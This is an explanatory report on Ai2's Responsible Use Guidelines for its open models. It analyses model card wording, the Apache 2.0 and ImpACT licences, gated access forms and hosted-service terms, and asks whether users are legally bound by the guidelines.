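# Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines for OLMo, Tülu and Other Open Models

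## What are the Responsible Use Guidelines, and what do they ask of users?

The Responsible Use Guidelines are a policy from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) on how people should use the models and other material it releases. Ai2 keeps the guidelines on its website and links to them from its model pages, usually next to the name of the licence.

Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. According to its *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024), the late Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded it in 2014. OLMo, spelled "Olmo" since the third generation, is a series of language models that Ai2 trains from scratch so that researchers can study how such models work. Tülu is a family of models that Ai2 makes by training existing models further, so that they follow instructions better. Molmo, a related family, handles images as well as text. Ai2's *Privacy Notice* describes all the institute's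 activities as serving "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes". Ai2's model pages repeatedly use a similar phrase, "research and educational use".

### Weights, licences and model cards

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machine. Parameters are the numbers, billions of them in most of these models, that training adjusts and determine what the model produces. Some of these models can run on a single graphics card. Ai2 released Molmo 3 in two sizes in December 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) that the 4-billion-parameter version needs a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and the 8-billion version one with 24. Someone who runs a model this way sends nothing to Ai2, and Ai2 cannot see the prompts or switch the model off.

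A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Ai2's launch post of November 2025, *Olmo 3*, calls this whole chain the "model flow" and offers full traceability back to the training data. The European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *OLMo*, records that Ai2 released the training data for the base model of Olmo 3.1 and documented its use. Tülu 3 only partly meets the definition. Ai2 released the data, code and recipes for its own stage of training, but it built the model on Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2's page for the smallest version, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, says that the size and composition of the text used to train Llama are unknown.

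A model card is a page that is released with a model and describes its origin, licence, intended use and limits. Ai2 publishes its model cards on Hugging Face, the site where most people download open models.

A permissive licence lets people use, change and redistribute a work with few conditions. Apache 2.0, the one Ai2 uses most, allows any use, including commercial use, and mainly requires that anyone who redistributes the work keep its notices. A use restriction is a licence or contract term that forbids particular uses. Meta's Llama 2 licence contains such terms. The guidelines are hard to classify because Ai2 attaches them to models whose licence contains no use restriction.

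### What Ai2's other documents establish about the guidelines

The guidelines would not open as a web page or a PDF at the time of writing, in December 2026, so this report does not cover their date, definitions and exceptions, or the uses they prohibit or discourage. Ai2's earlier licences contained binding use restrictions, but that is not evidence that the guidelines repeat them.

The guidelines existed by the middle of 2024. Hugging Face user Mihaiii complained in *The link to the AI2 responsible user guidelines is broken*, with a screenshot from late June of that year, that access to a model required agreement to the guidelines but the link to them didn't work. The reply gave the address of a PDF.

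Ai2 links to the guidelines from the cards for its language models and for models that read images, and it makes following them a condition of using the services it hosts. Its September 2024 terms allow it to delete anything a user submits that in its "sole judgment" violates the terms, and Ai2 specifically names the guidelines in that sentence. The guidelines therefore appear to include at least one standard for the text or images themselves, in addition to any rules about what the models are used for.

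The only consequences Ai2 has stated concern hosted services, where it can remove content and suspend access. None of the cards discussed below mentions a penalty. Neither the cards nor the terms provide a dedicated address for reporting misuse. The terms list a general legal contact, and the recent Olmo cards list a contact for technical questions and errors in the card.

The model cards' guidance on use is almost entirely advisory. They recommend that users weigh the risks and check the facts. Ai2's terms do prohibit users from introducing malware, flooding the services with traffic or bypassing their protective measures, but these rules protect Ai2's own systems and are not part of the guidelines.

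### The wording on the model cards

On its model cards from the autumn of 2024, Ai2 stated the intended use in one sentence and referred readers to the guidelines in the next. Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 13B SFT*, the card for a 13-billion-parameter model, describes OLMo 2 as "intended for research and educational use", followed by "For more information, please see our Responsible Use Guidelines." The Tülu 3 card and Ai2's *Molmo 7B D 0924* use the same two sentences with only the subject changed.

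By December 2025, when Olmo 3.1 came out, Ai2 had merged the two sentences into one. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* describes the model as "intended for research and educational use in accordance with Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines". Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)*, which covers a newer model with a different internal design, has the identical line. Both cards print it twice, in the model description and under the licence heading.

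This small change shifts the meaning. In the older wording, the guidelines are further reading, so a researcher who ignored them would still be within the use Ai2 intended. In the newer wording, they help define the intended use, so a research project that conflicted with them would fall outside it. Neither version contains "must" or "may not", or lists any forbidden uses. Both describe what Ai2 intends, and whether that binds anyone who downloads the weights is a separate legal question. Ai2 gives no reason for the rewording on the cards. It may have been meant to narrow the intended use, or only to shorten the sentence.

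The licences on the model cards vary more than the wording about the guidelines. Olmo 3.1, Olmo Hybrid and the 2024 Molmo model are released under Apache 2.0 with no other terms. OLMo 2 also uses Apache 2.0, but Ai2 adds that some of its training data came from the outputs of other companies' models, so Google's terms for Gemma apply too. Ai2 releases Tülu 3 under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, along with the Gemma terms and Alibaba's licence for Qwen, so its users have three documents to read besides the guidelines.

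Ai2 released its newest models in a single week, as part of a series of open releases called "Beyond the Model" that it announced on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* followed a day later and presents a "fully open" 4-billion-parameter agent that carries out research for a user. The series closed on 3 December with Molmo 3. Writing for Ai2 in *Molmo 3*, Wiggers (2026) describes the model as having open weights, data and code. Ai2's *Molmo3* collection on Hugging Face offers both sizes for download. 智东西 reports that the weights are under Apache 2.0, though the training code had yet to appear. On Ai2's own figures, the permissively licensed 8-billion-parameter version beats OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 13 areas of visual ability.

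Ai2 was blunter on the model card for an early OLMo that it had tuned to follow instructions. *Update README.md*, an edit to that card by natolambert, calls the model "a research artifact, not a consumer product" and states that "All users of this model are responsible for how they use the model." It explains that the model has no safety filter or safety training data because it is intended for researchers who want to understand the safety properties of language models and developers who build safety tools for them. It says developers should be cautious and consider safeguards against bias, loss of privacy and other harms, and everyone should check the model's statements before relying on them.

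That last line and the phrase about a consumer product are missing from the later cards for OLMo 2, Tülu 3, Molmo, Olmo 3.1 and Olmo Hybrid. One reason may be that the models changed. Ai2 reports "limited safety training" on the OLMo 2 card, whereas it reported none on the early card. The OLMo 2 card's comparison table lists a safety score of 82.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 54.0 for the first-generation OLMo-7B-Instruct. On the Olmo 3.1 card, Ai2 still warns that users can easily prompt models of this kind, without safety filtering, to produce harmful and sensitive content, that such content can also appear unintentionally, and that many of the model's statements are inaccurate. The 2024 Molmo card has no section on risks, so its link to the guidelines is the only part that directs readers to questions of misuse.

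### Three cases

Since the cards and the terms are what a user can go by here, it is worth seeing how far they reach.

Suppose a university group wants to test whether Olmo 3.1 describes job applicants differently according to their ethnicity. The group downloads the weights, runs several thousand prompts, some written to draw out slurs, and publishes its findings. This is research on any reading of the card, and Ai2 has said it wants such work. In its *research principles*, Ai2 treats the safety of language models as an unsolved research problem and shares its own safety data, benchmarks and safeguards. Because the training data is also open, the group can search it for the source of any bias it measures in the output. Releasing the slurs as a dataset would raise a harder question. A rule against harmful content with no exception for research would prohibit the release, but the cards contain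 neither such a rule nor a research exception. If the group had used Ai2's hosted demonstration site instead of its own machines, Ai2 could delete the prompts at its discretion, whatever their purpose.

The position is less clear for a company that puts the same model behind a customer-service chatbot. Apache 2.0 permits the product, but the next sentence on the card gives the model's intended use as research and education, which doesn't cover customer service. The most natural reading is that Ai2 built and tested the model for one purpose and allows others without vouching for them. On that reading, Ai2 is warning the company more than restricting it, and the company has to provide its own safeguards, starting with a filter, because the model comes without one. If the company used Tülu 3, it would also have to read Meta's licence before turning to Ai2's guidelines. If it used a service hosted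 by Ai2 instead, it would be relying on a service that Ai2 describes as built for "experimental and research use" and not intended to be accurate or reliable.

Ai2 does not define "research" or "education" on the cards, so it is unclear which uses count as either. A firm that sells a mathematics tutor is both educational and commercial, and one that runs a chatbot for profit and publishes a study of the conversations is arguably also doing research. If the guidelines define the two words, those definitions would decide both examples.

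The last case is a bank that lets a model approve or refuse loans. Ai2's terms come close to addressing this, but only for its hosted services. They describe these services as "not intended to be used as a replacement for human-decision making", and users agree not to rely on any output without confirming it independently. An automatic refusal does both things Ai2 warns against, and the person harmed by a mistake is an applicant who never saw the terms.

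If the bank downloads Olmo 3.1 and runs it in its own data centre, that passage no longer applies, because it covers services, not weights. The model card still applies, and lending to real customers is plainly not the use it describes, though testing the same model on invented applicants would be ordinary research. The card's advice to verify facts and consider the risks would also weigh against the scheme, as would its warning about biased output. But the card does not mention credit, employment or any other decision about a person's life, and it does not require a human to take part.

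Even the passage in the terms doesn't make clear what counts as a replacement. A loan officer who reads each file and sometimes overrules the model has clearly not been replaced, but one who signs off forty recommendations an hour still has the job while deciding very little. Ai2 gives no test for telling the two cases apart.

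## Are users legally bound by the guidelines?

Whether users are legally bound depends mostly on how they get the model. Ai2 makes compliance with the guidelines a term of using its hosted services, and it asks people to promise compliance before they download certain models. Someone who downloads OLMo has probably not made that promise. The terms for hosted services are explicit, but the conclusions about downloads are inferred from licences, model cards and access forms, and a court could read those documents differently.

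### What Apache 2.0 permits

A copyright licence is permission to do things that the owner could otherwise forbid. Under section 2 of *Apache License 2.0* (2004), as listed in SPDX's public catalogue of software licences, each contributor to a work permits the user to copy, adapt and distribute it, and to license it to others. The permission is worldwide, free and irrevocable. The user of a language model released under this licence may therefore copy the weights to a server, train them further and sell the result.

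Section 3 covers patents, which can stop someone from using an invention even when they may copy the code. Each contributor lets the user make, use and sell the work under any of the contributor's patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. If the user sues anyone, claiming that the work infringes a patent, the user's patent licence for that work ends on the day of filing. The licence contains no other termination clause.

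The conditions in section 4 apply only to people who pass the work on. They must include a copy of the licence, mark any files they changed and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. If the work came with a NOTICE file, they must reproduce its attributions too. A company that runs a model on its own machines without passing it on has no obligations under this section.

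The remaining sections grant no right to use the owner's trademarks, disclaim warranties and make the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the work. No section limits who may use the work or for what purpose.

Section 1 defines the licence as sections 1 to 9 of the document, so a sentence about the guidelines on a model card is not part of it. Under section 4, the contents of a NOTICE file are for information only and cannot modify the licence, so the guidelines would not become licence terms even if Ai2 put them in that file.

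If Ai2's licence limited what its models could be used for, it would no longer count as open source by the usual standard, the ten-rule test in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Rule 6 forbids a licence to restrict use "in a specific field of endeavor", and its first example is a ban on business use. A licence for research and education only would fail, as would one that allowed every business except surveillance, because the rule makes no exception for harmful fields.

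A licence that fails the test doesn't meet the definition, but it can still be valid, and the owner can sue over breaches of its restrictions. The Open Source Initiative's note on rule 5 allows a licence to warn users about export controls and remind them to obey the law, but not to incorporate those controls as terms. Ai2's arrangement for OLMo looks much the same, with an unrestricted licence and a separate reminder.

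### Downloading OLMo

An engineer at a small company that runs a paid gardening forum could download Olmo Hybrid from Hugging Face to draft replies to members' questions, and nobody would ask her to accept anything. The model card includes a line of code that fetches the weights by name. She could copy it and start work without reading the sentence about research and educational use "in accordance with" the guidelines. Hugging Face counted 57,111 downloads of this model in a single month.

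If she does read it, her best argument is that stating what a product is intended for doesn't forbid other uses. A builder who buys a ladder intended for household use has broken no agreement. Ai2 names the licence in one sentence and states its intention in the next, and the licence doesn't mention intended uses.

Ai2's drafting supports this reading. *OLMo 2 1124 7B Instruct preview*, an older Ai2 model card, describes OLMo 2 in a single paragraph as "intended for" research and education but "subject to additional terms" from Google. Ai2 didn't use the second phrase for the guidelines, though it evidently knew how to attach further terms to a model.

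The contrary argument rests on the words "in accordance with", which contracts often use to set a standard that someone has to meet. On the newer cards, the sentence containing these words comes straight after the one about the licence. Ai2 can offer whatever rights it has in the weights on any terms it likes, including Apache 2.0 plus one further condition. On this view, the two sentences make a single offer, and the engineer may have the model only if she follows the guidelines.

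That reading is possible but strained. "In accordance with" describes the use that Ai2 intends, so the sentence is only a statement of intent. The reading would also make the Apache 2.0 label misleading, since that license allows commercial use, and courts often resolve unclear wording against the party that wrote it. She is therefore probably not bound, though a cautious company could ask Ai2 to confirm this in writing.

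If a court did find a condition, copying the model outside it could infringe copyright. But it is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, because an automated process sets the numbers. If it doesn't protect them, the engineer needs no copyright licence to copy them, and Ai2 would have to show that she had agreed to a contract.

People who redistribute a model can also leave the sentence out. Fishfishfishfishfish's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct*, for example, is a converted copy of OLMo 2 on Hugging Face. Its 73-byte card gives only the Apache label and the name of the original model, with no mention of the guidelines. Apache 2.0 does not require the uploader to repeat Ai2's statement of intended use, because the statement is not one of the notices that section 4 protects.

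### Ticking the box for WildGuard

The engineer also wants to screen abusive posts, and chooses WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that classifies prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard* has the same Apache 2.0 label, but this time she has to fill in a form with her name, organisation, location, email address and intended use. She also has to tick several boxes, one of which begins "I agree to use this model for research purposes" and requires that use to follow the guidelines. Access is then automatic, so nobody at Ai2 has to approve the use she described.

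The box adds a promise that the OLMo download didn't require. She makes that promise in exchange for the files, which is probably enough to form a contract. Apache 2.0 doesn't clearly cancel it. The licence has no clause that sets aside other agreements between the same parties, and she can promise not to do some of the things it permits.

The engineer's promise is narrower than the wording on the OLMo cards, which includes education. It also fits badly with the rest of the WildGuard page, where Ai2 lists content moderation as an intended use and warns about the mistakes the model can make in an automated moderation system. Screening posts on a live forum is therefore a use the card describes, but it is hardly research. If Ai2 objected, the engineer could cite the card and the licence label. But Ai2 would have a real argument, because the box she ticked is more specific and she actively agreed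 to it.

It is less clear what Ai2 could win in a lawsuit. The form includes no penalty or choice of court, and because Ai2 gives the model away, it would struggle to show that it lost money. The user would probably keep her copyright licence, since nothing in the Apache text makes it depend on her promise to follow the guidelines. People who ticked such a box in the summer of 2024 may have a further defence, as at least one user found that the link to the guidelines was dead.

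It is also unclear whether the engineer or her employer made the promise. She typed her employer's name, but the box's wording is in the first person and doesn't mention the company. Ai2 was more careful in its *Asta Scientific Corpus Tool License Agreement* (2025), which covers hosted tools for building research agents. Under that agreement, the person who accepts explicitly binds their organisation too.

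Suppose she gives a copy of WildGuard to a friend at another firm. A contract generally binds only the people who make it, and the friend didn't tick anything. Apache 2.0 allows the transfer if she includes the licence and notices, and under section 2 the friend's permission comes directly from the contributors. Ai2 doesn't ask her on the form to get the same promise from anyone else, so the friend probably isn't bound by it. The *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), from an earlier family of Ai2 licences, was broader and treated use of the material alone as agreement.

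The engineer's own position is slightly weaker. If she knew that her friend wanted WildGuard for a commercial product, Ai2 might argue that handing it over was not use "for research purposes". But the Open Source Initiative requires the rights in an open-source licence to pass to each new recipient without a further agreement. It also warns that compulsory click-through acceptance can interfere with ordinary redistribution. Ai2's gate covers only copies downloaded through it.

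Like WildGuard, the model described in Ai2's *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak* is gated, and anyone who accepts the guidelines and completes the form gets access automatically. The model is labelled Apache 2.0, but Ai2 built it from Meta's Llama 2, whose licence restricts use. Ai2 can license only the rights it holds, so Meta's restrictions probably still apply.

### Using a model that Ai2 hosts

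The position is much clearer if the engineer tries some prompts on Ai2's demonstration site before choosing a model. The Terms of Use effective 25 September 2024 allow people to use Ai2's services "only in compliance with the Terms including specifically our Responsible Use Guidelines", and using a service counts as accepting the terms.

She could still argue that she never saw them. Courts often ask whether a website gave fair notice of its terms, and acceptance based only on use is easier to challenge than acceptance by clicking. Ai2 adds click-through agreements to some of its AI services, and she would have little basis for this argument if she had used one of those.

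Ai2 can remove a user's content or suspend their access without notice and without first proving a breach. The terms also transfer Ai2's rights in a model's output to the user, but only "subject to your compliance with the Terms". If a user broke the guidelines, Ai2 could argue that it never transferred those rights, assuming it had any to transfer.

She would also have to cover Ai2's losses and reasonable legal fees arising from a breach. Ai2 limits its own liability to $100 or the amount she paid for access in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Washington State law governs the terms, and any lawsuit has to be filed within one year in a court in King County, which includes Seattle.

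Ai2's Asta agreement places a similar obligation on a narrower group of users, who agree to comply with the guidelines and may use the tools only for academic and non-commercial research and benchmarking. Ai2 may monitor use to check compliance and may disable a user's access key at any time. If the guidelines conflict with the agreement, the agreement prevails.

Ai2 may have replaced the 2024 terms. In the version history of Ai2's *DMCA Policy*, which covers copyright complaints, the last entry that mentions the Terms of Use is from September 2024. But Ai2's privacy notice lists two updates dated 1 December 2026 without naming the documents. According to the notice, the terms also prohibit users from uploading sensitive personal data to any service without authorisation. The 2024 terms apply that rule only to submissions such as contact forms, so either the notice describes them loosely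 or newer terms exist. Ai2 reserves the right to change the terms at any time and treats continued use as acceptance, so the current version binds users.

None of these terms, notices or cards mention any enforcement of the guidelines, whether by lawsuit or by suspension. This is weak evidence that Ai2 has never acted, because it could close an account without announcing it. In the December notice, Ai2 does reserve the right to keep records, including submitted content, when it suspends someone over a suspected violation.

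### Could the Terms of Use cover downloaded weights?

One passage in the terms defines "Services" to include software, content, documentation and "other materials" that Ai2 makes available. Read alone, that definition could cover downloaded model weights as well as hosted services, and the guidelines would then bind everyone who downloaded OLMo.

But the same sentence limits the definition to what Ai2 provides "under these Terms of Use", and Ai2 provides OLMo under Apache 2.0. Under a later clause, Ai2's software may also include open-source software "governed by its own licenses". A lawyer for Ai2 could reply that weights are not strictly software, or that the terms are, by their own wording, the entire agreement about the services unless Ai2 has signed another one.

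But the broad reading, in which the services include the weights, is hard to reconcile with the Apache licence. The terms' section on intellectual property forbids users to copy, modify or distribute material from the services without express written permission, while the licence invites people to do all three with the weights. The licence could count as the written permission, but then the licence governs the weights. The more sensible reading is that the terms cover the engineer's session on the demonstration site and Apache 2.0 covers her download. Breaking the terms on the site would not cancel her licence for the weights.

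If she used OLMo through another company's hosting service, that company's terms would apply. Ai2's would not, unless the company had adopted them.

### Terms that come from other companies' models

Some Ai2 models also come with other companies' terms, which may bind a user even where the guidelines do not. OLMo 2, for example, carries Google's Gemma terms because of its training data.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* bind people who accept them and cover distribution of both Gemma and "Model Derivatives", including offering a model over the internet. Whether they apply to OLMo 2 depends on whether a model trained on Gemma's output is a derivative of Gemma, and whether someone who never dealt with Google has accepted them. Ai2's card is a reason to take the terms seriously, but Google would have a harder case against someone who downloaded the copy with the 73-byte card, which doesn't mention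 Gemma.

Tülu 3 is a simpler case because Meta's Llama licence applies to it directly. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative has not approved this licence. Ai2 ships a notice file with the weights (*Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B / notice.txt*) that mentions the Llama, Gemma and Qwen terms but not the guidelines.

Meta's licence takes effect when someone accepts it or accesses the Llama material, and Meta can terminate it for breach of any term. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the licence and a separate Acceptable Use Policy prohibit some uses, and lists a contact address for researchers and institutions whose projects are prohibited. If the engineer replaced Olmo Hybrid with Tülu 3, Meta's restrictions would bind her, though Ai2's guidelines probably still would not.

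## How did Ai2 move from binding restrictions to guidelines?

Ai2 used to write use restrictions into its licences. In 2023 it released a Tülu model for non-commercial research only, and then designed a family of licences for OLMo that prohibited certain uses. By the summer of 2024 it had released OLMo under Apache 2.0, lifted the restrictions on OLMo's training data and started linking to the Responsible Use Guidelines.

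### The tulu-7b licence

Ai2's *AI Model License Agreement* covered tulu-7b, an early Tülu model with 7 billion parameters. People accepted the license by clicking "I Accept" or by using the model. It let them copy, change and distribute the model for non-commercial research, but banned using it for commercial or production purposes, the military, nuclear technology, surveillance or biometric processing, such as identifying people by their faces. The surveillance ban included research on surveillance, and all the bans also applied to data the model produced.

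An appendix added thirteen general prohibitions. Five concerned harm to other people: exploiting minors, harassing or defaming someone, impersonating someone, spreading personal information that could be used to hurt them, and spreading false information to do harm. Three covered discriminating on legally protected grounds, discriminating based on a person's behaviour or personality, and manipulating people who are vulnerable because of their age or condition. The other five ruled out breaking the law, publishing text without saying that a machine wrote it, making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, giving medical advice, and producing information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum cases.

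Further rules applied to five fields. In insurance, users could not set premiums, reject claims or predict who would make one. In medicine, they could not diagnose a condition without human oversight. They had to label realistic synthetic audio and video. They could not predict criminal behaviour from personal data, which included addresses, heart rates and brain scans. The surveillance rules barred them from inferring anyone's race, religion, gender or employment history.

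Some of these rules were inconsistent. The general list banned medical advice and interpreting medical results, but the rule for medicine banned only unsupervised diagnosis. Users had to obey both, so a diagnosis checked by a doctor probably still broke the licence.

The surveillance rule also got in the way of safety research. It would have barred a linguist from testing whether tulu-7b could guess a writer's gender from an essay, even for non-commercial research on privacy risks. The rule's only exception allowed users to infer age and medical conditions to make software or hardware more accessible.

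Any breach ended the licence automatically, with no warning or time to correct it. Ai2 could also end the licence at any time by giving notice.

### The ImpACT licences

Ai2's next licences grew out of a staff hackathon in 2022. According to GeekWire, the researcher Alvaro Herrasti proposed a "software license for the common good" there, and Ai2's general counsel, Jennifer Dumas, went on to lead the project. Ai2 (2023) announced the ImpACT licences in its August 2023 newsletter, explaining that regulation could help prevent harmful uses of AI but would take time, and that institutions needed a way to act in the meantime. Stable Diffusion, Llama 2 and Falcon, three prominent open-weight models, already had licences that restricted their use.

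ImpACT stands for impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. *ImpACT Licenses*, Ai2's plain-language summary, explains that Ai2 would rate each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk and set the terms according to that rating. GeekWire gives the example of public data and health data, which an ordinary licence might treat alike because both are datasets. The licences did not cover code, which Ai2 released under ordinary permissive licences, or hosted services, which had their own terms.

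Users could run the material and build on it privately at every level. The levels differed in what people could pass on to others.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the original and build on it internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distribute the original | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Distribute a derivative | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |

Ai2 defined derivatives broadly, and in the summary the term includes models trained on an Ai2 dataset or on text that an Ai2 model had generated. Distribution included offering a model over the internet, so a company that adapted a high-risk model could use it internally but not in a public chatbot. Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) also kept the rights to any derivative for Ai2, while the low-risk licence gave them to the user.

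The main condition on distribution was that anyone who passed on the material had to bind the recipient to the same restrictions. If a university adapted a low-risk model and gave it to a start-up, the university had to put the restrictions into an enforceable agreement, and the start-up had to do the same with its own customers. The WildGuard form contains no such requirement. The ImpACT approach's weakness was its reliance on every distributor in the chain. If one left the restrictions out, Ai2 would have had a claim against that distributor but a much harder case against anyone further down the chain.

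Anyone releasing a derivative also had to tell Ai2 what it was for, normally in a Derivative Impact Report. Ai2 said this online form would take a few minutes, and planned to show the completed reports on its website. It also tried to make honest disclosure safe by ending a user's licence on the day they sued someone else based on what that person had disclosed in a report. But Ai2 relied on developers to complete the reports in good faith, and a developer with a harmful purpose would have had little reason to describe it.

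The penalties were more gradual than those for tulu-7b. Ai2 had to give written notice of a serious breach, and the user had 30 days to fix it. If the breach concerned a use restriction and the user did not fix it, Ai2 could end the licence and publicly announce the violation. The user then had to delete every copy of the material and stop using any derivative that broke the restrictions. Ai2 also reserved the right to cut off access remotely, though it had almost no way to do this for weights stored on someone else's computer.

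Users agreed that a violation would cause Ai2 irreparable harm and that the harm might not be measurable in money. This clause was meant to help Ai2 get a court order against a violator.

### The six restrictions in version 2.0

Version 2.0 of the licences took effect on 8 January 2024. The low-risk and high-risk licences have the same list of restrictions, in an annex called Exhibit A. Users may not use the material for:

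1. military weapons, nuclear weapons technology or nuclear proliferation;
2. military surveillance, including research on it;
3. generating or spreading content without clearly disclosing that a machine produced it;
4. real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement;
5. fully automated decision-making with no human involved, unless the user has done the necessary checks and put safeguards in place against harmful outputs and malicious uses;
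6. predictive work in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, such as predicting that a person will commit fraud.

The list does not include chemical or biological weapons. A separate export control clause mentions them, but only as purposes that export laws prohibit.

Exhibit A treats academic dishonesty differently from the six restrictions, which use the words "You will not". Under the heading "Expectations", Ai2 says it "expects" that users will not submit a model's output as their own work in an academic setting. A student who handed in an essay written by the model would have gone against this expectation, but probably would not have broken the licence. Ai2 was therefore already separating requests from requirements some months before the first trace of the guidelines.

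### Dolma, OLMo and the change of licence

Ai2 released Dolma, the text collection it built to train OLMo, in August 2023. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly four-fifths of them from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. Ai2 rated the collection medium risk. Researchers could train models on it and release those models with the restrictions attached, but they could not repost the collection. To download it, they had to accept the licence and give their name, affiliation, location, email address and intended use.

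The licence drew criticism straight away. The Decoder's *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs* reports that critics objected to the number of clauses and argued that Dolma was open but not open source. The second argument had merit under the Open Source Initiative's test, which doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use, because the licence excluded military weapons.

A different objection concerned Ai2's right to impose the terms. In *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, hac541309 asked how Ai2 could put its own licence on Wikipedia, whose licences require people to share adapted text on the same terms, or on Project Gutenberg's books, which are in the public domain. These two sources supply only about a quarter of one per cent of Dolma's tokens, but the question also applies to the rest of the text, which Ai2 did not write either.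 Two other parts, C4 and peS2o, were already available elsewhere under the open data licence ODC-BY, so anyone who disliked Ai2's restrictions could get that text without them.

Ai2 designed the ImpACT licences with OLMo in mind and, according to its summary, planned to use them first for that project. But when it released OLMo in February 2024, less than a month after version 2.0 of the licences took effect, it chose Apache 2.0. For about ten weeks, the model was free of restrictions while its training data, Dolma, remained under the ImpACT licence. Wolfe, in *Dolma, OLMo, and the Future of Open-Source LLMs*, called both completely open source while noting Dolma's ImpACT licence.

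This left outside developers worse off than Ai2. According to Ai2's explanation of the licence, a model trained on Dolma was a derivative, so a laboratory that trained one had to pass the restrictions on. Ai2 was not bound by its own licence and could train on the same text without attaching restrictions. A laboratory might have disputed Ai2's explanation, because the legal text of version 2.0 covers modified data and works that count as derivative under US copyright law, and it is unclear whether a trained model is such a work.

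The mismatch ended on 15 April 2024, when Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY. That licence lets people copy, change and redistribute the data if they credit the source, and it lets them release derivatives on other terms. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used Dolma in ways the institute had not expected. They had trained multilingual models, tested cheaper training methods and tried to predict what data closed models were trained on. Their feedback persuaded Ai2 that work like this needed a more flexible licence.

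None of those uses is on version 2.0's list of prohibitions. The likelier obstacles were the ban on reposting the collection, the reporting requirement and the duty to pass on the restrictions. Ai2's explanation is therefore about inconvenience to legitimate researchers. In that explanation, Ai2 does not say that the prohibitions were wrong or had failed to prevent misuse, and it does not explain why it had earlier chosen Apache 2.0 for the model.

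Ai2 also let people who had downloaded Dolma under the old licence use it under the new one without downloading it again, and let those who had released derivatives drop the restrictions. A commenter in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* pointed to the switch and thought that OLMo probably met the initiative's definition of open-source AI.

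### When did the guidelines appear?

The earliest trace of the guidelines is Mihaiii's complaint about the broken link in late June 2024. The guidelines were clearly in use by then, but they could be older. In its April post about Dolma, Ai2 reaffirmed its commitment to responsible development without mentioning them. The best guess is that they first appeared between mid-April and late June, though Ai2 could easily have left them out of a post about a dataset licence.

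The access form for Ai2's *Dolma* automatically granted access to anyone who accepted the medium-risk ImpACT licence and filled in the fields. The WildGuard form works the same way and asks for the same personal details, but has the guidelines in place of the licence. It still asks users to describe their intended use of the "low risk artifact(s)", a phrase left over from the old system. WildGuard is labelled Apache 2.0, a licence that has no risk levels.

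The guidelines gained more legal weight on 25 September 2024, when terms took effect that made them a condition of using Ai2's hosted services. Ai2 later changed how its model cards refer to the guidelines, from "for more information" to "in accordance with", but this does not show whether it had edited the guidelines.

That question can't be settled without a dated sequence of versions, and none is available. The ImpACT licences had a version number and an effective date, and Ai2 promised that users would stay under the version they had accepted. The September terms refer to the guidelines without a date or version number, so someone who used the demonstration site that autumn would need a saved copy of the guidelines to prove what they had agreed to.

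### What happened to the old prohibitions?

Ai2 had already cut back its prohibitions before it turned to guidelines. The tulu-7b licence and version 2.0 of ImpACT covered different releases, so some of the differences between them may reflect what was being released more than a change in Ai2's thinking, but nearly all of them are toward fewer prohibitions.

| Subject | tulu-7b, 2023 | ImpACT 2.0, January 2024 | Change |
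|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Prohibited | No general ban | Dropped |
| Military and nuclear use | All military purposes and nuclear technology | Military weapons, nuclear weapons and proliferation | Narrowed |
| Surveillance | All surveillance, including research | Military surveillance, including research | Narrowed |
| Biometrics | All biometric processing | Real-time remote identification in public for law enforcement | Narrowed |
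| Undisclosed machine-generated content | Prohibited | Prohibited | Kept |
| Fully automated decisions | Prohibited if they harm legal rights | Allowed with checks and safeguards | Softened |
| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | Producing information for any such use | Predictive uses | Narrowed |
| Medicine and insurance | Specific prohibitions | No specific rule | Dropped |
| Harassment, impersonation, discrimination and exploitation of minors | Specific prohibitions | No specific rule | Dropped |
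| Academic dishonesty | No specific rule | An expectation | Added, without a ban |

A researcher who used tulu-7b to summarise papers on nuclear power station safety could have broken the ban on nuclear technology, but the narrower ImpACT ban covers only weapons and their spread. Users still had to follow the law after Ai2 dropped a prohibition, so someone who used a model to defraud people by impersonating a bank would have been in breach with or without a specific ban.

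The ImpACT list may have shrunk between its first version and January 2024. When Dolma was released, McKay reported in *Allen Institute Unveils Dolma, Largest Open Training Dataset for Large Language Models* that its licence prohibited military applications, surveillance and generating disinformation. Version 2.0 has no general ban on surveillance, and it mentions misinformation only as one of the malicious purposes that safeguards on automated decisions should prevent. However, McKay may have summarised the original list loosely.

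The item-by-item comparison can go no further because the guidelines would not open in December 2026. Ai2 may have kept any of the six restrictions in them word for word, weakened it or dropped it. Outside the guidelines, the September 2024 terms come closest to the old list on automated decisions. Ai2 says in those terms that its AI services are not intended to replace human decision-making. This describes the services' purpose, whereas Exhibit A had set a rule.

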